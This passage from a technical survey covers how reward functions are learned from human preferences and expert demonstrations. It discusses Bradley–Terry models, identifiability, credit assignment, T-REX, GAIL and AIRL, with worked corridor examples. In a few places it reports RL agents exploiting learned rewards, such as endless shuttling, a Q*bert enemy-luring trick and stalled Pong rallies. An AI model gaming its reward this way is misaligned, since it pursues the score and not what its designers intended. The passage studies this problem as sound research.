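where $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the preferred and rejected clips, $\bar B$ averages the features over a clip, and $z$ is a vector that describes the task. The task vector plays the part of the anchor. If the features are not orthonormal, a fixed matrix remains between the two vectors and the match is no longer exact. In practice an extra loss makes them approximately orthonormal.

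The equivalence concerns the formula, but the data are still a person's judgements, and the model still assumes that these depend on the summed reward. Yang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. A script generated most of the preferences from the true returns. The method averaged 795 on four walking and balancing tasks, compared with 601 for a variant that used a separately trained Bradley–Terry reward model. Both variants use the same model of choice, so the improvement presumably comes from tying the score to the pre-trained features. Pre-training also estimates how actions lead to later features, so the agent can turn $z$ into action values without planning from scratch.

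The main kinds of comparison, and the functions that researchers usually obtain from them, are:

| Favoured example | Contrasted with | What the score estimates | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's behaviour | Agent's own behaviour | Log density ratio | Reward |
| State that counts as success | Other states | Log density ratio | Reward |
| State reached some time after an action | State drawn at random | How much likelier the action makes that state, as a logarithm | Value of the action for reaching that state |
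| Clip a person chose | Clip the person rejected | Sum of rewards, if people judge what happens in the clip | Reward |
| Clip a person chose | Clip the person rejected | Sum of optimal advantages, if people judge the decisions | Advantage |

The last two rows have the same data and the same loss, and only the assumption about the judge differs.

### What unlimited preferences leave open

Knowing every choice probability exactly may not be enough to identify the reward, because several rewards can predict the same choices. Adding 0.2 to the reward of every step raises the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice between them. This is harmless in a task that never ends, since every policy gains equally. But the corridor task can end, so the agent would now gain more by wandering forever than by finishing, as it did with the bonus for steps to the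 right.

Comparisons also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, unless we know how noisy the judge is. Doubling the rewards and halving the judge's sensitivity to them gives the same choices. Rescaling doesn't change the optimal policies, but the scale matters if a designer combines the learned reward with another one, such as a penalty for using energy.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data unchanged. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. If all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, an agent that only needs an optimal policy can use any of them.

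For preferences, Skalse and colleagues assume a Bradley–Terry judge with a known noise level who compares the discounted returns of clips. If the judge compares clips of every length, the choices determine the reward of every possible step, because the judge can compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. If the noise level is 1 and the judge picks the step over the empty clip 73 per cent of the time, the step's reward is about 1. Few real datasets contain comparisons like this. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length. Clips of one fixed length, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, leave at least the reward's additive constant undetermined.

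Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal less. Shaping lowers the return of every path by the potential of its starting state, so it cancels out of a comparison if all starting states have the same potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping terms of this kind and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach are all that these comparisons leave undetermined. The agent can still find an optimal policy, but the comparisons don't show which kind of function it has learned. If every walk in the corridor starts in cell 0, the potential can be $V^*$, and the original reward and the table of optimal advantages predict the same choices between whole walks. Comparing single steps would distinguish them. For left against right in cell 1, the original reward predicts an even split, while the advantages predict that the judge picks right 54 per cent of the time.

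A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only which of two returns is higher, while a noisy judge's error rate also shows how far apart they are. Take a one-step task in which a safe action leads to outcome B and a risky action leads to A or C with equal probability. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C rank the outcomes in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. The safe action is worth 1 in both cases, but the risky action is worth 1.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so the better action differs. If the perfect judge could also compare gambles, only the scale, the shaping terms and the unreachable steps would remain undetermined.

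Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people make errors for reasons other than a small difference in return, such as inattention, their error rates may be weak evidence of how much better one clip is than the other.

### What an expert's behaviour leaves open

An expert's behaviour also provides comparisons of a sort, because choosing one action means passing over the others. Inferring a reward from such behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. An expert who always goes right in the corridor might receive 1 for reaching the exit, lose 1 for every step, or receive a penalty only for going left. All three rewards make going right the only optimal action in every cell. If the exit moved to the left end, the penalty per step would make the agent go left, while the penalty for going left would keep it away from the exit.

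Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy leaves open every change to the reward that preserves the set of optimal actions in each state. An expert who sometimes errs reveals more, provided the errors follow a known pattern. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\right].$$

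This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with action values as scores. The expert's choices show how action values differ within each state, which gives the optimal advantages if $\beta$ is known, but they don't determine the level of $V^*$. They also can't distinguish a reward from any potential-based shaping of it.

Letting the reward depend on the next state adds another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward of 11 for X and −9 for Y has the same average and leads to the same behaviour. If the agent later works in an environment where the action always leads to X, the learned reward for the action is 11 instead of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, and that the average reward there can take any value. Anything computed from $Q$ has the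 same problem, because $Q$ contains only the average. A reward that depends only on the state and action avoids this problem, but the shaping terms remain.

### Watching the expert in two environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness, with weight $\lambda$. Such an expert takes every action with some probability. They prove that for any function $v$ of the state there is exactly one reward $r(s,a)$ that makes the observed policy optimal and has $v$ as its optimal value:

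$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right].$$

The first term is the expert's advantage, with the bonus taken into account, and the other terms together form a shaping term with potential $-v$. The data don't constrain $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $n$ unknowns free, one for each state. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the advantage and treats the expert as if it ignored the future. Cao and colleagues note that many methods do this implicitly.

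A second environment or a second discount factor can supply the missing information. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 10$ goes right from cell 1 of the corridor about 82 per cent of the time, whether its reward is the original one or the table of optimal advantages. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Under the original reward, the distant exit is worth almost nothing from cell 1, so the expert goes right only 52 per cent of the time. The advantage table penalises going left immediately, so an expert with that reward still goes right 82 per cent of the time.

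For the type of expert they study, Cao and colleagues write the formula above for each of the two environments and subtract one from the other. This cancels the unknown reward and leaves $nk$ linear equations for the $2n$ unknown values of the two functions $v$. If the environments differ enough for these equations to determine one of the functions up to a constant, the formula then gives the reward, also up to a constant. The calculation requires both policies, the dynamics, the discount factors and $\lambda$. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

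A deadline can serve the same purpose, because an expert behaves differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues prove that watching an expert under a deadline can determine an unchanging reward up to a constant, if the reward for the final state is known. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the expert can stay put at the start and that the deadline allows at least one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state. The corridor meets this condition with a deadline of five steps. If a researcher can instead choose the environments freely, an algorithm in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) estimates a reward on $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$ using a number of environments that grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

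### The same problem in economics

Economists met this problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from decisions with long-term consequences. In their models, each option has a payoff now and an expected value later, and the person also responds to random influences that the researcher cannot see. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that if the distribution of these influences is known, the choice probabilities determine the differences in value between the options. For one common distribution, the difference between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their choice probabilities, as for the Boltzmann-rational expert. Hotz and Miller used this result to study how American couples chose between no contraception, temporary methods and sterilisation, without re-solving the couples' whole planning problem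 for every candidate set of preferences.

The payoffs in each period are harder to recover. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that a researcher must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences, and the present and future payoffs of one reference option. For every such choice, exactly one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data. For any model in which people plan ahead, there is therefore another that fits equally well in which they ignore the future. The second model treats differences in long-run value as differences in immediate payoff, so a researcher who applies it to people who plan ahead mistakes an advantage for a reward.

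If only the discount factor and the distribution are fixed, we can still learn from the data how two plans compare. In one plan, the person takes a given option now and the reference option next time. In the other, the person takes the reference option both times. Under both plans, the person chooses optimally after that.

Researchers usually just assume a discount factor, according to Abbring (2020). They can try to estimate it by finding a variable that affects the future but not today's payoffs, although Abbring shows that this does not generally single out one value. The assumption matters most when circumstances change. Hotz and Miller note that predicting how people will respond to a new policy may require solving their decision problem again, and a researcher needs to know the payoffs to do that.

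## Rewards learned from preferences between trajectories

The most direct way to use people's choices is to assume that people choose by comparing rewards, learn a reward function from their choices, and then optimise it. Researchers had tried this on small problems for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work with neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but most later methods keep the basic design.

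### Two clips and a choice

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a policy gradient algorithm trains its policy on the rewards that a second network predicts.
2. The program cuts *segments*, clips one to two seconds long, from the recordings and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare.
3. The program trains the reward network on the choices collected so far.

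The network gives each step a reward $\hat r(s,a)$. The sum of these rewards over a segment is called its *partial return* because it leaves out everything after the segment ends. These partial returns are the scores in the Bradley–Terry model.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Without this assumption, one mistaken answer when one trajectory is clearly better would shift the learned rewards far in the wrong direction.

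To choose the next queries, they trained several reward networks, each on a different random resample of the choices. The program drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions varied most. If three networks predict that $A$ wins with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a person's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three predict 0.5, they all rate the clips as about equally good. This rule is crude, and on some tasks random queries worked better.

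The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human choices per task. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow, but on the driving game Enduro it outperformed an agent trained by a similar algorithm on the true score. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function, using 900 choices made in under an hour.

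The researchers had to keep collecting choices during training. When they collected them all at the start, the reward network learned only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

The instructions told people to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. That makes partial return a reasonable model of their choices, but the learned reward may still anticipate the future. In Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking a car, although the game gives points only for the overtaking itself. Something similar may have happened when a program made the choices instead, strictly by the true reward. With 1,400 of these choices, robots trained on the learned reward did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network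 had given positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, as a value function does.

### Doing better than the demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that collects all the judgements in advance. It starts from a handful of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The Atari experiments used 12, which give 66 pairs. To get more training data, the program repeatedly picks two demonstrations, cuts a short stretch from each, and labels the stretch from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a worse demonstration can contain a good stretch. For most of the Atari games, the stretch from the better demonstration also had to start no earlier than the other, which favours rewards that rise as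 the game progresses. A reward network learns from these pairs, and an agent then optimises the learned reward with no further human input.

The table gives scores for the best of three training runs. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which paid online workers compared the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct ranking | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, workers' ranking |
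|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games when the demonstrations were ranked correctly, and in five when the workers ranked them. In a separate test on a hopping robot, performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot demonstrations by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better, and got comparable results on most tasks.

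A reward learned from ranked demonstrations can take an agent further than copying them. Suppose three recordings show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, ranked from worst to best. An agent that copies them perfectly runs at 3 metres per second at best. A reward proportional to speed fits the ranking, and an agent that optimises it will run as fast as its body allows. The ranking is essential because it rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any demonstration optimal but gives them all the same score.

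However, a reward that rises up to 3 metres per second and then stays flat fits the ranking equally well. The data contain nothing about higher speeds, so whether the agent improves depends on how the network extrapolates. Brown and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted and true returns for play much better than the demonstrations. They agreed well in five games but less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the agent got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. On a four-legged robot the method failed, and the robot covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 in the best demonstration.

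### One label, many steps

A choice between two clips reflects the total reward of each, but the agent needs a reward for each step. Working out which steps account for the totals is called *credit assignment*.

Take two three-step clips from the corridor, both starting in cell 1. In clip A the agent goes right three times and reaches the exit. In clip B it goes right, left and right again, and ends in cell 2. The true partial returns are 1 and 0, so a Bradley–Terry judge picks A 73 per cent of the time. However often we repeat the question, the answers tell us only that the two sums differ by 1. Many rewards meet this condition, including these three:

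| Move | True reward | All blame on one step | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 (once in A, twice in B) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Right from cell 2 (in A) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right from cell 3 (in A) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Left from cell 2 (in B) | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| **Sum for A minus sum for B** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

If each move has its own reward, starting at zero, training ends with the reward spread evenly over the steps. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of rewards in A minus the sum in B. Each time A is preferred, the update raises the reward of every step in A in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ and lowers that of every step in B by the same amount. The loss depends only on the sums, so it does not distinguish the step that mattered from the others. Going right from cell 1 is a good move, but it ends up with a negative reward because it occurs twice in the losing clip and only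 once in the winning one.

The three rewards lead to different behaviour, and only the true reward gets the agent to the exit. Suppose every move that appears in neither clip has a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the evenly spread reward, an agent in cell 2 gets a return of 0.475 by finishing and about 1.32 by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. Under the reward that puts all the blame on one step, finishing gives no higher return than walking into the wall forever.

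In this example, if the judge compared all possible three-step clips often enough, the answers would determine all eight rewards up to an additive constant. In a task with millions of states and a few hundred labels, most of the gaps in the comparisons remain, and the learned rewards there depend on how the network generalises.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the reward a standard network learned for a simulated robot arm was almost flat within each clip. In one task, more than 40 per cent of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of the learned ones were around 0.4 to 0.5. They argue that the loss stops separating two clips once the better one scores higher. This is too strong, because the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is still close to a half at that point and shrinks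 only gradually. The equal treatment of steps seems to me the more likely cause.

Their remedy is to use one expert demonstration. Steps that resemble something the expert did get more weight in the clip's sum of rewards, so they also get more of the credit. With 200 labels, this raised the average success rate over eight tasks from about 42 to 69 per cent.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues add information about the dynamics to the reward network. The standard network scores each step independently, without regard to where the action leads. They also train part of it to predict the next state, using all of the agent's experience rather than only the labelled clips. On a simulated walking task with 50 labels, this raised the agent's return over the course of training from 21 per cent to between 62 and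 66 per cent of the return obtained with the true reward. One of their two versions collapsed on object-handling tasks.

Shorter clips would make credit assignment easier, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand what a very short clip showed. They also found that the network learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper, uses whole trajectories because labels based on the partial returns of short segments do not match human judgements well.

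 The price, as the paper's authors acknowledge, is that credit assignment becomes harder.

### Training on clips, acting on steps

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that the trouble arises because the loss depends only on sums of the learned scores over segments, while the agent uses the scores for single steps. In the corridor example, the evenly spread scores rank the two clips correctly but still penalise a good move.

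Their solution is to use whole segments in both stages. They fit a score $\hat A(s,a)$ with the usual loss, but interpret it as an advantage, on the view that people judge decisions rather than rewards. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, and every action in a segment $\tau$ gets the same weight, based on the segment's total:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{\tau} \exp\left(\frac{\hat A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right) \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \hat A(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \hat A(s,a).$$

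A small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the best segments, and a large one makes the policy copy all segments almost equally. With the even-spread scores and $\lambda = 1$, actions in clip A get $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of those in clip B, so the policy goes right from cell 2 with probability 0.73. If each action were weighted by its own score, the probability would be 0.62.

Taranovic and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on ten robot-arm tasks. With 500 preferences, the average success rate was 78 per cent for segment weights and 67 or 63 per cent for single-step weights, depending on the type of network. With 50 preferences, the rates were about 51 per cent for segment weights and 40 or 44 per cent for single-step weights. The two methods are identical when segments are one step long, and the single-step version got sharply worse as segments grew to about 16 steps.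 In another test, the researchers trained the scores on 64-step segments and shortened only the segments used to update the policy. The success rate fell from 78 per cent with 64-step segments to 64 per cent with 8-step segments.

However, the data favoured segment weights because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate. Most of the labels also came from an expert policy's action probabilities, not from people. In a small test with ten human judges and two tasks, the method came first on both, but its lead on one was only about two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

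The same update would not work well with a reward in place of the advantage. A clip that starts in cell 3 and steps to the exit has a partial return of 1, while three optimal steps from cell 0 have a partial return of 0. Both clips have a total optimal advantage of 0 because every step is optimal, but weighting by partial return would favour the clip that starts near the exit. An agent that learns a reward therefore still has to run policy optimisation, which adds up single-step rewards along sequences that no judge has seen. Some errors in the learned reward cancel, but the optimised policy will favour sequences in which they add up to a high score, as in the shuttling between cells 2 and 3. *VaDar* (2026) lists this kind of exploitation among the main limits of learned rewards, along with the amount of data they need and the difficulty of scoring progress consistently over long tasks.

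### Checking a reward before optimising it

Training an agent on a reward to see what happens is slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a cheaper check, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. It measures how well the ranking of trajectories by return agrees with a person's ranking:

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the person. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

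Suppose a reward function gives a safe drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash then has an expected return of 4, which is more than the return from staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward function ranks the other five pairs as most people would, so the Kendall's tau coefficient between the two rankings is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

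Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. But the coefficient weights every pair equally, even those that matter most to an agent's choice. With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, and a reward that swaps only the best two still scores 0.97, although an agent using it to choose among the 12 would pick the second-best. The coefficient still seems useful in practice. In a study with 11 practitioners, they chose the better of two reward functions 93 per cent of the time when they could see the coefficient, up from 65 per cent when they could not.

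In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards hit the landing pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. Both figures are very uncertain because each group had only five or six people.

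The researchers then turned the coefficient into a training loss. For a pair whose returns differ by $\Delta$ in favour of the preferred trajectory, the loss is

$$1 - \tanh(\alpha\Delta) = 2\left(1-\sigma(2\alpha\Delta)\right).$$

This loss is twice the probability that a Bradley–Terry model assigns to the wrong answer, whereas the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right one. A pair that the model gets badly wrong therefore has almost no influence on training with this loss, which helps if the label was a mistake. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, agents trained with this loss averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for the usual loss. On three simpler tasks, the differences were not statistically significant.

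The new loss discards information about how strong a preference is. If most people pick A over B, the loss keeps falling as the learned reward of A rises relative to that of B, however narrow the majority. The learned reward may then be a poor guide to risky actions, as it may be when the judge never makes mistakes.

All these methods need recorded trajectories to compare, and recording bad behavior can be dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that needs no recordings. Language models first discuss the task and write a few measurable features, such as the severity of a lockdown and the share of the population in critical condition. The program then invents trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature, collects preferences between pairs of them, and fits one weight per feature. This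 largely avoids credit assignment, since each label has to be divided among a few weights instead of hundreds of steps. However, the reward can depend only on what the features measure.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and traffic control, with two target rewards for each. A language model chose between trajectories based on a realistic written description of the goal. In four of the six cases, the reward learned from these choices had a higher alignment coefficient than a reward written directly by a language model. For one insulin target, the coefficient was 0.85 for the learned reward and 0.27 for the directly written one. For one pandemic target, both coefficients were below −0.3, so both rewards ranked most pairs of trajectories the wrong way round. They have not yet tested whether people can make sensible choices between invented trajectories,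 some of which could never happen.

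## Rewards learned by telling an expert's behaviour from the agent's own

*Adversarial imitation* requires only recordings of an expert, so nobody has to rank trajectories for the agent to learn from. The method treats the expert's behaviour as better than the agent's and trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell them apart. The agent then receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

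Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL. They objected that inverse reinforcement learning produces a function the agent must still optimise, when the aim is usually just to act like the expert. They also proved that inferring an unrestricted reward from an expert and then optimising it, with a bonus for randomness, leads to a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. GAIL therefore tries to match the expert's visits directly, by repeating four steps:

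1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a training step towards separating these records from the expert's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert.
3. The program gives each of the agent's steps a reward of $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is higher the more the step resembles the expert's.
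4. A policy gradient algorithm changes the policy slightly to raise the return.

Suppose the expert in the corridor always goes right and the agent starts by tossing a coin. With equal numbers of samples from each, the best discriminator gives these results in the first round:

| Cell | $D$ for "right" | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0 |
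| 2 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0 |

Going right always earns more, so the policy starts to improve. But an agent that fully optimised this table would never finish. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from cell 3 is 5.9 for shuttling between cells 3 and 2, but only 1.79 for exiting. GAIL avoids this by updating the discriminator after every small change to the policy, so each reward guides only the current policy. The more the agent shuttles, the rarer its exits become relative to the expert's, and the higher the reward for exiting.

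Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while copying the recorded actions never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Copying did better on a simple reaching task. Although GAIL needed few demonstrations, it needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

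### What is left after training

If training succeeds, the agent's behaviour matches the expert's and the discriminator can only guess. It then outputs 0.5 at every step, so the reward is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the agent does. A new agent trained on this reward in the corridor would get a return of about 2.4 by walking straight to the exit and 6.9 by wandering forever. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function.

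A real discriminator seldom becomes perfectly flat, but its final state may be no more useful than a flat one for training a new agent. It has learned to separate the expert from the latest version of the agent, and may have lost what it learned from earlier versions. A new agent starts out behaving like one of those earlier versions. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem in their method by also training the discriminator on the agent's behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

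The discriminator can also be uninformative at the start of training. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how an untrained agent may behave so differently from the expert that the discriminator classifies every step correctly. If $D$ is close to 0 for everything the agent does, all its rewards are close to 0, and the agent can't tell which steps were better than others.

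### Keeping the information in the score

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, to end training with a usable reward. The loop is much the same as GAIL's, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The program knows the agent's policy $\pi$ and inserts its probabilities, so only $f$ has to be learned. To see what $f$ becomes, let $d_E(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ be the shares of time that the expert and the agent spend in state $s$. The best discriminator learns a density ratio, so its odds must satisfy

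$$\frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{d_E(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)}{d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The fixed form makes the same odds equal to $e^f/\pi(a \mid s)$. The agent's policy cancels, leaving

$$f^*(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + \log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

Once the agent matches the expert, the second term is zero and $f^*(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s)$. The discriminator's output is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but $f$ is still higher for actions the expert is more likely to take.

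This score is an advantage. Fu and colleagues assume the kind of expert that Cao and colleagues study, with a weight of 1 on the bonus for randomness. The logarithm of such an expert's action probability is the advantage, with the bonus included, so

$$f^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

AIRL rewards the agent with $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$. The second term, averaged over the agent's own actions, is the bonus for randomness. The policy update therefore uses $f$ as a reward. This is safe in the original environment because the advantage is a shaped version of the true reward.

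In a world with two rooms, X and Y, and two buttons, "stay" and "switch", each step earns 1 if it starts in Y and 0 if it starts in X, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The same choices are available from both rooms, so $V^*(Y)-V^*(X)=1$, and a press that leads to Y is worth 0.9 more than one that leads to X. The expert therefore chooses Y 71 per cent of the time. The learned $f$ is −0.34 for a press that leads to Y and −1.24 for one that leads to X.

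Like the corridor's table of advantages, this score misleads an agent once someone swaps the controls. After the swap, an agent that starts in X presses "switch" and stays in X forever. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics. A *disentangled* reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics, and they prove that such a reward can depend only on the current state.

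### Splitting the score

They therefore split $f$ into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

In a deterministic environment with a true reward $r(s)$, the optimal advantage is $r$ shaped with $V^*$, so $g = r$ and $h = V^*$ is one solution. By the theorem, under certain conditions, every other solution differs from this one only by constants. In the two rooms, comparing the two presses from the same room gives $0.9\,[h(Y)-h(X)] = 0.9$, so $h(Y)-h(X)=1$. A press that leads to a given room has the same score from either room, so $g-h$ is the same in both rooms and $g(Y)-g(X)=1$, which is the true difference in reward. After someone swaps the buttons, the program can discard $h$ and train a new agent on $g$, and the agent will learn to press "stay" in room X.

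The theorem requires several things:

- The expert is optimal in the sense above, and training has found the best $f$.
- The true reward depends only on the current state, so it contains no cost for particular actions.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The states are all *linked*. Two states are linked if there is a state, possibly one of the two, from which the agent can reach either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

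The last condition, which Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*, keeps shaping terms out of $g$. The corridor meets it only because walking into the wall leaves the agent in cell 0. Without that move, every step would go between an even cell and an odd one, and no link would connect the two groups. Adding 0.9 to the reward in every even cell and subtracting 1 in every odd cell would then be potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 in the odd cells, so the expert's behaviour could not rule out this change. In a new environment where the agent could stand still, an agent trained on the changed reward would stop in an even cell and collect the added 0.9 at every step forever.

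Fu and colleagues also state a version of the result for environments with random transitions, but its proof has a gap. The proof concludes that all possible next states of a state must have the same potential, when only the average potential must be the same for every action. If both buttons lead to X or Y with equal probability, the rooms are still linked, but the expert presses the buttons at random under every state reward, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward. The result therefore also requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead.

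### Moving the reward to a new environment

In small random environments, the actions usually differ enough to determine the potential up to a constant. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on problems with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. Requiring all four actions in each state to lead to the same average potential gives 48 equations for 16 potentials. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when it could also depend on the action. After the researchers changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

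In a harder test, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze. It had to go left around a wall during training and right in the altered maze. Only the state-only AIRL reward led new agents to the goal consistently. The state-action version rewarded them for taking the old path, which was now blocked. The unchanged GAIL policy scored −29.9. Agents trained on rewards from GAN-GCL, an earlier design that classifies whole trajectories, scored about −40 and −42.

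The researchers then trained a four-legged robot, the "ant", to run, and disabled and shrank its two front legs for the transfer test. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What was carried over | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −58.8 |

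With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait it had never needed before. But it scored only about 41 per cent as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The results for GAN-GCL are weak evidence about transfer because it also did badly on most of the original tasks.

A reward that depends only on the state can also make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On the Half-Cheetah running task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, while the expert scored 1,811.

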